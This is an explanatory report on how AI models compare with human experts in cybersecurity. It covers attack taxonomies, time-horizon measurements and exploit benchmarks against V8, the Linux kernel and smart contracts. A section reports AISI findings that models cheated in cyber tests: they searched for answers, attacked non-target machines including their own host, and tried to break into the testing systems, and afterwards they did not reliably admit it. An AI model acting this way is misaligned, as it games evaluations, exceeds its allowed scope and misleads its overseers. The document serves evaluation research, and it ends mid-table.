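# Whether AI could far outperform people across cybersecurity, and how widely its current skills extend

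## What cybersecurity work consists of and what it would mean for AI to far exceed people at it

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and the data on them against people who try to read, change or disable them without permission. The field also includes attack, which is practised by criminals, governments and specialists whom companies pay to break into their systems and report how they got in. General-purpose AI models, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now used for both attack and defence. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a review for American decision-makers, describes large recent gains in these models' ability to find flaws, write attack programs, automate operations and help with repairs.

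How far AI could outperform people at cybersecurity depends partly on what the work includes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a catalogue of civilian cybersecurity jobs, which lists 41 work roles and 942 tasks (NIST, 2025). The catalogue doesn't cover the whole field, because NIST has removed two categories, Cyberspace Effects and Cyberspace Intelligence, which now appear in the Defense Department's own framework.

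### One intrusion, from first access to discovery

In an invented case that involves the main branches of cybersecurity work, a criminal group wants to extort money from a water company. ATT&CK, a catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, sorts intruders' actions by fifteen goals, and the group will pursue most of them.

It starts with reconnaissance. Members read the company's job adverts and staff profiles, probe its internet-facing machines and choose to attack a remote-access gateway, the device through which employees log in from home. They then look for a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what a system's security rules forbid. The gateway has every available update, so they can't use the published flaws. They need a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the people who maintain the system.

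The manufacturer keeps its source code secret, so the group buys the same model second-hand, copies the software off it and reverse engineers it, which means working out what a program does from its compiled machine instructions. After some weeks, one member notices that the gateway sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a user name but never checks the name's length. A long enough name overwrites whatever is stored next to that memory.

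At this point the group can crash the gateway but can't yet control it. To control it, the group needs an exploit, a program or sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability to gain access. Modern systems shuffle the layout of their memory each time they start, so an attacker who can overwrite a stored address doesn't know what new address to put there. The group has to find a second flaw that leaks a location in memory and combine it with the first.

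The exploit gives the group a foothold on one machine. There the group finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and uses it to log in to other machines, a stage called lateral movement. One of these, a file server, holds encrypted backups. Reading them without the key requires cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers or the ways people use them. The backup software encrypts every file by combining it with the same secret stream of bits. Combining two of the encrypted files cancels out that stream and leaves a mixture of the two originals, which a patient person can untangle. If the software had used a sound modern cipher properly, the group could not have read the backups. They contain passwords for the engineers' workstations.

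Throughout the attack, the group also has to avoid being noticed or stopped by security tools and staff, which is called evasion. It works during office hours and uses the administration tools already on the machines, so that its activity resembles ordinary maintenance. It also switches off logging on one server. These are different skills, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) splits its old evasion heading into Stealth, for blending in, and Defense Impairment, for breaking the tools that defenders rely on.

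The engineers' workstations control pumps and chlorine dosing, so here the group moves from ordinary computing to industrial control systems. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), this equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years, against three to five for office machines, and much of it runs operating systems that no longer receive security updates. That helps an intruder, but the guide also notes that the communication protocols may be proprietary and that predicting what a command will do to a physical process often takes expertise in that process. Someone who can take over any office computer may lack that expertise.

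Then an analyst at the water company notices that a server has stopped sending logs. This is monitoring. NIST defines an "event" as any observable occurrence on a computer system, even a single login attempt, so most of the work is deciding which events to ignore and which few add up to an incident. During incident response, which comes next, handlers confirm the intrusion, cut off the affected machines, trace what the group touched and restore what it damaged. They also reverse-engineer the programs the group left behind. Lawyers, managers and press officers take part too. According to NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), organisations used to finish most recoveries within a day or two, but now often need weeks or months.

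The last step is patching, which repairs the flaw itself. The manufacturer writes a fix for the gateway, and the company installs it that night. Patching the pump controllers takes longer, because the vendor and the company must both test any change, and a shutdown takes days or weeks to schedule.

### How specialists divide the attacker's skills

Irregular, a company that tests the cyber skills of leading AI models, has published the scheme it uses to decide what to test. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, in its version of April 2025, has five top-level skills:

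- intelligence gathering and reconnaissance
- development of malware and other attack tools
- execution, meaning the use of existing tools, including whatever is already on the target
- operational security, meaning staying hidden during an operation and hard to identify after it
- "infection vectors", the ways in, which cover finding flaws, exploiting them, spotting known flaws on live systems and tricking people

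Irregular separates a skill from a domain, the setting in which someone applies it. Reconnaissance from outside the water company and reconnaissance from its file server have a similar purpose but almost nothing else in common. Industrial control, mobile phones and attacks through a supplier's software are all domains. Irregular lists code-breaking separately as a "strength", a rare advantage that lets an attacker strike far more targets or get into hardened systems, which their owners have patched and configured to resist skilled attackers.

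An AI's high score on a test of finding flaws in web applications is evidence about one skill in one domain. The same AI may or may not be as good at finding flaws in a pump controller.

Irregular leaves out planning and orchestration because they are not unique to cybersecurity. It leaves out general coding ability for a similar reason: coding probably correlates strongly with cyber skill, but so might a good command of English, and there is no clear place to draw the line. These are reasonable choices for a test designer, but Irregular also reports that weak planning commonly holds AI systems back. A model could do well on all five skills and still fail against the water company, because none of them covers deciding that an encrypted backup is worth a week's effort. The scheme also covers only attack, so it leaves out the work of the analyst who noticed the missing logs.

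### Narrow tools and general systems

Software has outperformed people at parts of this work for decades. A scanner for one type of flaw, such as web forms that pass a visitor's text straight to a database, sends thousands of test inputs and checks the replies for signs of the flaw, faster than any person could. But it would miss the gateway's memory error because it was written to test web forms. The machines in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a US government contest between fully automatic systems, did much more than a scanner but still worked on programs built for the contest.

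A general system can take up a target that nobody prepared it for and learn how it works. It would read the gateway's manual, examine the software, guess at a weakness, write a small program to test the guess, and revise the guess if the test failed. Irregular gives a modest example from its own evaluations, in which capable models write their own software to make sense of unfamiliar material, such as a long recording of network traffic, logs, and the configuration files of a private network.

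The scanner lacks generalisation, which is success on kinds of task, target or setting that differ from those a system was trained or tested on. Many narrow tools together could cover much of the field, and both attackers and defenders combine them this way. Someone would still have to choose among the tools and handle the problems that none of them fits.

### Three meanings of "outperform"

People who say that AI outperforms humans at security work may mean that it does the same work faster or more cheaply. They may mean that it beats the best specialists, by finding flaws they missed or staying hidden where they would be caught. Or they may mean that it has done something no specialist has done. One of these claims can be true in a branch of security work where the others are false.

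*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) gives figures showing that AI's advantage over people can differ between speed and cost. It reports tests from 2025 that compared an AI system called CAI with people on 54 capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles solved by recovering a hidden string. The table gives totals for four of the seven kinds of puzzle.

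| Kind of puzzle | CAI, time | People, time | CAI, cost | People, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 9 minutes | 4 days 20 hours | $0.83 | $5,642 |
| Forensics (examining digital traces) | 7 minutes | 4 days 16 hours | $1.78 | $5,461 |
| Exploiting compiled programs | 1 day 3 hours | 21.5 hours | $93 | $1,042 |
| Cryptography | 2 hours 39 minutes | 1 hour 14 minutes | $2.03 | $60 |

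CAI was hundreds of times faster than people at reverse engineering and forensics, but slower at exploitation and cryptography. It was cheaper at everything. The models behind it are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to what AI can do today, and the larger ratios are doubtful even for 2025. In the same paper, people's times on the "very easy" puzzles add up to almost ten days, compared with about three hours for the hardest. The number of puzzles at each level may explain some of the difference, but more likely the clock was often running while nobody was working. The human costs were calculated by multiplying those same hours by a wage, so the same doubt applies to them.

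Speed can help defenders less than it seems. A model might write the fix for a pump controller in a minute, but the water company would still wait for its planned shutdown to install it. More broadly, the National Academies say that attackers' work is easy to compress into fewer steps and less time, while monitoring, checking alerts and coordinating a response are harder to compress.

Attackers and defenders also need different rates of success, because an attacker has to find only one way in while a defender has to cover all of them. An attacking system that fails nineteen times in twenty could still be worth running against thousands of companies, at least if its failures don't get it detected. But missing one intruder in twenty is a serious fault in a monitoring system, however quickly it reads the logs.

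The clearest example of AI doing what no specialist has done would be in cryptanalysis. A system that broke AES, the standard cipher for much of the world's stored data and internet traffic, would have surpassed every human cryptanalyst, even if it took a year and cost a fortune. The same system might be very bad at moving through an office network undetected.

### A proposed definition of superintelligence in cybersecurity

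Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose the term "cybersecurity superintelligence" for the point at which machine intelligence "surpasses the best humans across virtually all cyber disciplines". They list these disciplines as reverse engineering, exploitation, cryptography, forensics and hardware. The system must also lead across industry sectors, including ordinary IT, industrial control and robotics, and do so under the realistic constraints of incomplete information, adaptive opponents and limited resources. The paper's abstract gives a looser definition, which requires AI to exceed the best human capability in speed and strategic reasoning but doesn't mention breadth.

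The authors have a commercial interest in the idea. Fifteen of the seventeen work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company, and the paper presents three systems that its authors helped to build as the steps towards superintelligence. The company offers one of them, CAI, by yearly subscription and as a private installation for governments and large firms, according to its product page, *CAI*. The paper declares no competing interests. The commercial interest is a reason to look closely at what the authors count as progress towards superintelligence, but it doesn't make their definition a bad one, and the longer version is demanding.

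They say that speed is not enough, and they base their claim of superior strategy on a system called G-CTR. It maps the possible routes of an attack, calculates the attacker's and defender's best moves against each other, and gives the result to an AI agent as advice. In 44 trials on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence, the advice raised the agent's success rate from 20.0% to 42.9%. In contests between attacking and defending agents, the best setup beat AI without the advice by two to one. These results show gains over other AI systems, but no human strategist took part in either comparison, so they can't show that the system reasons better than people do.

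To meet the longer definition, a system would have to compete against leading specialists in each discipline, on targets new to both, with the same information and time. Some of those targets would have to be industrial, and active defenders (people or AI systems that watch a network and respond during an attack) would have to be protecting them. Five disciplines in three sectors already make fifteen combinations, and the authors don't say how many a system could lose and still lead in "virtually all". They also don't list monitoring or patching among the disciplines, and they concede that real delegation of incident response decisions to AI is not yet possible.

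The phrase "the best humans" is also ambiguous. No one person is expert in all fifteen combinations, so AI has to be compared with a different specialist each time, or with a team of them. A system that came a close second to every specialist would fail the definition, even though it would have a wider range of skills than any living person. The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for measuring AI's cyber skills, so each developer chooses its own measure. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, as it appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), is based on what a model can do to hardened systems and doesn't compare it with people. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues require only that AI surpass the best humans by any margin, although the definition of superintelligence they quote as their model, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom,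 requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance.

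## Self-contained tasks timed against human experts

Capture-the-flag puzzles are easy to mark because a system either recovers the hidden string or doesn't, but the score is hard to interpret because adding easy puzzles to the set would raise it. One way to address this is to time people on the same puzzles. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes an expert, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the measure for software work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and other groups have since applied it to hacking.

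### How to measure a time horizon

METR hires skilled professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average. They try to finish each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI will get. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If three experts finish in one, two and four hours, the human time is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it mostly relies on experts' estimates.

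Then it runs the models. Each one works through a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. METR makes six independent runs at each task and marks every run as a success or a failure. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which here falls from nearly 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, p is the model's chance of success and t is the experts' time on the task. Fitting adjusts h and β until the curve matches the recorded successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

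Suppose the fit gives a model an h of two hours and a β of 1. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are then h divided by t. The odds are four to one (80%) on a 30-minute task, even (50%) on a two-hour task, and one to four (20%) on an eight-hour task. The model therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be two hours but the 80% horizon would shrink to seven and a half minutes, so a horizon means little when quoted without its success rate.

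The horizon measures how long tasks take human experts, not how long the AI works, and models usually finish much faster. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to complete a reverse-engineering task that might take an expert about 12 hours, Digital Today reported. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On METR's tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

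Because METR counts only successful human attempts, each task has a human time but no human failure rate. A model that solves 80% of two-hour tasks would have the same horizon whether it was more or less reliable than the experts who set the two-hour mark. Tasks that no expert has finished have no human time at all. A long horizon is therefore good evidence that an AI can do expert work without help, often much faster, but it can't show that the AI does things the best specialists can't.

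### Doubling times for hacking and for software

AISI has a suite of "narrow cyber tasks", self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses them to estimate 80% horizons. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in September 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes.

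AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date to estimate the doubling time, which is how long the best models' time horizon takes to double. In November 2025 it estimated 8 months, or growth of 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, or 5.9 times a year, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer. The earlier estimate was based on fewer models. Leaving out any single model moves the later estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

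Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then scored well above both trends. AISI said it couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. It returned to the subject in July with an analysis of computing effort. As of late October 2026, its blog listed no newer estimate of cyber horizons, although AISI had tested later models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for other kinds of behaviour.

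The design of AISI's suite limits how precise these figures can be. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. It also stops each model after 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

The other main series for hacking comes from *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*, a study by the Australian non-profit Lyptus Research that applied METR's method to attack tasks (discussed in Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452*, 2026). Ten security professionals took part in the human side of the work, according to the founder's grant report (Manifund, *What this grant produced*). Using 291 tasks, the study found that time horizons doubled every 9.8 months for models since 2019 and every 5.7 months for models since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive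 cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). The best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of roughly three hours.

A forerunner of that study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), found a similar doubling time of about five months, but a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Going from six minutes to three hours takes about five doublings, yet the models that reached three hours came out only about eight months later. That is far faster than either study's own trend, so most of the difference must come from the method. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists weaknesses in the early work, including that each model had a single attempt. Many of the human times also came from competition records of the fastest team to solve a puzzle. If a champion team needs ten minutes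 for a puzzle that takes a typical expert an hour, a model that solves it is credited with only a ten-minute task. Peters agreed with a commenter that this could explain much of the low horizon.

For software tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days for models since 2023. AISI recalculated METR's figure at 80% success, starting from late 2024, to make it comparable with its own.

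| Series | Tasks | Success rate | Models since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 50% | 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 50% | 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR | Mainly software | 50% | 2019 | 6.5 months | 3.6 times |
| METR | Mainly software | 50% | 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
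| METR, recalculated by AISI | Mainly software | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

For recent models, all three groups estimate a doubling time of between four and six months. This agreement is reassuring, but less so than if the estimates were independent. The groups use the same method on many of the same models, and METR's tasks include some from cybersecurity. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite, its estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while its estimate for the whole period hardly changed.

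Doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's measure with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes, and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes on AISI's tasks falls within that two-to-30-minute range. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern as METR's, some of the rapid growth up to early 2026 was relatively easy to achieve, and each doubling beyond half an hour represents more progress.

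### How the token budget changes the result

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write during one attempt. Lyptus initially gave models two million tokens. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex retry its failed tasks with ten million, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, The Decoder reports.

Some of that rise may come from giving the model a second chance at the tasks it failed, rather than from the extra tokens. In the invented example above, if every failure were bad luck, a second try at each failed task would lift the 50% horizon from two hours to nearly five with no increase in token budget. Real failures are often consistent, as GPT-5's record on METR's tasks suggests, so the effect of a second try is probably smaller. Even so, Lyptus's threefold rise is an uncertain measure of the effect of extra tokens alone.

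AISI's evidence is firmer because it measures success across a range of token budgets. *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly two hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The larger budget also makes progress look faster. For models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

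Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time a human needed. It found a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, and gave examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The size of the effect is less clear than its direction, because these examples rise much faster than the exponent implies, if the exponent describes how tokens grow with time. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so even an exponent of 1.0 would raise thousands of tokens to millions, not billions.

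*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is the fuller study behind this work. It used results from ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and learned whether it had succeeded. All ten were still improving when they reached the token limit. On a set of medical questions, however, every model levelled off within the usual token budget. This is probably because extra tokens help most when a model can check its work, and a hacker can usually tell whether an exploit has run.

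McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models solved hacking tasks that older ones couldn't, solved the same tasks more consistently, and used fewer tokens. The first two gains were greatest on the harder tasks. The rising horizons are therefore unlikely to come only from using more tokens. An AISI study with Irregular in March 2026 found that models since November 2025 could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual test settings, whereas many earlier models quickly stopped improving as their budgets grew.

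However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. It hadn't published the full analysis when it gave that figure. The models also made only a few attempts at each task, so some of these reversals will be due to chance. If many are real, a model could have a longer time horizon than its predecessor but still be worse at particular jobs.

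Large token budgets are not very expensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. On AISI's narrow tasks, V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. An attacker who would otherwise pay an expert for 14 hours has little reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens, the cap AISI keeps so that it can compare models over time. AISI says this cap understates what the models can do.

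More tokens don't help equally with every kind of security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared capture-the-flag tasks with the kind of investigations analysts do in a security operations centre. Larger token budgets helped some models on the capture-the-flag tasks, but success in the investigations depended more on using the tools with discipline and finding the right records. AISI's jump from two hours to 14 therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to the work of the analyst at the water company.

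### When the tasks run out

Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. Test designers call it saturation when a model solves every task in the suite. Any sufficiently large value of h then fits the results, so the data can show that the model's horizon is long but not how long.

AISI's suite is close to that point. Its longest task takes an expert about 12 hours. Even with the 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the long tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons. The cap therefore also causes some of the failures needed to calculate a horizon, so the horizon partly measures how much a model can do with few tokens. METR has the same problem with software tasks, and warns that its measurements above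 16 hours are unreliable.

With only six long tasks, the estimates depend heavily on which ones were chosen. Suppose two of the six resembled puzzles whose solutions are widely available online. A model that had learned those solutions would seem able to do work that takes an expert a day, and the fitted curve would predict similar success on every other task of that length. AISI accepts that a larger sample could raise or lower its estimates.

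AISI also sorts its tasks into four levels by the experience they require, typically ten years or more for the top level. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on these expert tasks and 99% on those one level down, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Since it did almost perfectly on tasks of eight hours or more, many of its failures must have come on shorter ones. A task can take a person all day because it involves a lot of careful reading, which suits a language model, while an hour-long task can depend on an idea that few people would have. The logistic formula doesn't account for that difference. Once a model passes nearly every task in a suite, the few remaining failures may have little to do with length.

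The experience levels give a rougher measure of progress that doesn't depend on timing anyone. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models went from completing apprentice tasks in 2023 to completing their first expert tasks in 2025. That supports the general picture of fast improvement, but the evidence at the top level is also limited, because the 70-task version of the suite that AISI uses for historical comparisons has only eight expert tasks.

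### Models that break the rules of the test

A model can also get the right answer without doing the task. AISI counts it as cheating when a model takes a shortcut to its goal by breaking the rules or acting outside the task's scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it checked had tried this in its cyber tests without being prompted to. Some searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines that weren't the target, including the one they were running on, or probed the testing software to see if it would leak the answer.

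Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that searched the records may have missed some cases. AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated. When asked, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

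AISI's published scores are probably not inflated by much, since its staff read through the records by hand and, to the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating remains in the results. That check gets harder as models improve. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

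For a time horizon, what to do with a cheating run can matter more than anything the model did honestly. METR (2026) met this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, and calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
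| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. They vary so widely because much of the cheating occurred on the long tasks, of which there are few. If METR counts those runs as successes, the model's success rate barely falls as the tasks get longer, and the estimated length at which it would drop to 50% is far beyond the longest task in the suite. If METR excludes them, it has no data for several of the tasks that matter most. The standard method, which counts cheating as failure, is biased toward underestimating the model, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly.

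Cheating is especially hard to score in hacking tests, because a model that breaks into the scoring software has also found and exploited a weakness in a real computer system. Marking the run as a failure is right for measuring the intended skill, but it discards evidence of a related skill.

Refusals also cause errors in measuring skill, because some models decline attack tasks on policy grounds and tests normally score this as failure. *Beyond Success Rate* found that refusals could dominate the attack scores of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable models. A low score from a model with strong safeguards may therefore reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill.

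### Tasks unlike those in the suite

AISI says its horizons apply only to tasks similar to those in its suite. METR's software results show why this limit matters. METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test for success, and the models it tested did worse on messier tasks. They also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

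A capture-the-flag puzzle is more clearly defined than most hacking, because the solver knows that someone has planted a flaw and the flag confirms that the attack worked. The criminals who attacked the water company spent weeks on the gateway without knowing whether it contained a flaw they could use. They also had to avoid detection, which isn't necessary in a puzzle that nobody is monitoring. A 14-hour horizon on AISI's tasks is therefore not evidence that the same model could work for 14 hours inside a defended network, let alone that it could predict what a command will do to a chlorine pump. AISI tests longer attacks separately, on its cyber ranges.

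METR thinks its human times are probably longer than someone who already knew the system would need, because its experts start each task without that knowledge, much like a new employee or a contractor. An engineer who has maintained the same gateway for ten years might do in 20 minutes what takes one of METR's experts two hours.

A time horizon can understate AI's advantage on work that can be divided. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. Much security work is like this, such as checking every machine in a large company for the same misconfiguration. A thousand copies of a model with a one-hour horizon could finish such a job in an afternoon. Few companies could hire enough specialists to do the same, but the model's horizon would still be one hour.

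## Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

The writer of a capture-the-flag puzzle plants a flaw in it. For a test closer to a real attack, designers can use flaws that researchers found in popular products and developers have since patched. The software is then as large and awkward as anything an attacker would meet, and the designers know it contains at least one flaw. They still have to decide what counts as success. In several earlier tests, a model passed if it could crash the faulty program, but the criminals in the water company example could crash the gateway well before they could get in through it.

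Harder tests can also distinguish between models that score near the maximum on easier ones. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the UK AI Security Institute's puzzles. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that the models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, which hid a large difference in their ability to develop exploits. Two tests from May 2026 showed that difference.

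### From a known flaw to a working exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests AI models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript in web pages. Microsoft Edge and a lot of server software also use V8. Google defends it heavily and offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws. Each model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no example of an attack. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

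Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into five tiers, each giving the attacker more control than the one below, and check for 16 separate capabilities across them. An important barrier to reaching the higher tiers is V8's sandbox, which is meant to stop damage in one area of the program's memory from spreading to the rest. The table gives the number of flaws on which each model reached a tier in at least one of three attempts.

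| Tier, from the bottom | Capabilities checked | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 3 | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Control memory inside the sandbox | 4 | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Reach memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Take over the program | 2 | 0 | 1 | 18 |

A program, not an AI judge, does all the grading. For example, to test whether a model can read a piece of memory, the grader puts a fresh random number there and checks whether the model's program returns it. The grader runs this test three times with the memory rearranged, and the model has to succeed every time. Models submitted 429 programs with a fixed memory address written into them, and none earned credit. These checks make it hard to pass by copying a published exploit, although Lee and Brumley saw models draw on published techniques,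 much as human researchers do.

Mythos Preview ran code of its own choice by exploiting 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models did so under the same conditions, though GPT-5.5 succeeded on one flaw inside OpenAI's own coding tool. The weaker models' failures didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit, so more turns alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap. The same turn limit didn't mean equal effort, however, since an attempt cost an average of $204 for Mythos Preview and $51 for GPT-5.5.

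One of the 18 allows a direct comparison with specialists. The public exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lee had once discussed the plan the model used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the flaw, and that both had dismissed it as too complex. The model therefore did something that two experts had judged impractical, though this is a single case and they had rejected the plan without trying it.

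*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) scores models less finely but tests them much more widely. It contains 898 patched flaws: 520 in ordinary programs (such as video and encryption software), 185 in V8, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw, but it does not see the patch. It has two hours to produce an exploit that runs code without permission and retrieves a hidden string. There is no partial credit, and a second AI reads the record to check that the model used the intended flaw.

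In the main test, Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences such as randomised memory layouts. They then turned the defences on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Target | Flaws | Mythos Preview, defences off | Defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | Defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
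| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

These decades-old defences still stopped more than two-thirds of Mythos Preview's exploits and over four-fifths of GPT-5.5's. Mythos Preview was the stronger model overall, but GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, which Wang and colleagues consider the hardest of the three targets. GPT-5.5 also exploited 26 flaws that no other model did, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

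It's hard to say how good 157 out of 898 is, partly because an unknown number of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Models exploited 239 of the flaws in at least one run, including some six-hour runs. Wang and colleagues didn't test people on the same tasks, but part of the kernel set comes from kernelCTF, a programme to which researchers submit working exploits, so people have exploited at least those flaws.

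Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, so the value of a successful attack can be measured in money. In SCONE-bench, the third of these tests, a model has to both find and exploit the flaw, and its score is the amount of simulated money it steals. Cheng and colleagues used 12 exploits reported after 1 January 2026, later than the training data of any model they tested. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model.

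Cheng and colleagues also calculate that the sum stolen by Anthropic's models has doubled every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5. That is several times shorter than any doubling time for task length, but the sum stolen is a poor measure of skill because it depends on how much money each contract held. With only 12 contracts, one or two rich ones can account for most of the growth. The successful exploitation of all 12 is better evidence, because no model could have remembered the answers.

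### GPT-6 Astra's perfect score

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning effort setting, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). By then the scoring had changed slightly. A model gets full marks for a flaw if it runs its own code in any of five attempts. Otherwise, its score is the share of the 16 capabilities it demonstrated. A score of 100% therefore means Astra took over the program in all 41 tasks.

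The table puts the early ExploitGym results beside those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that announced the model.

| Model | ExploitGym | ExploitBench | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
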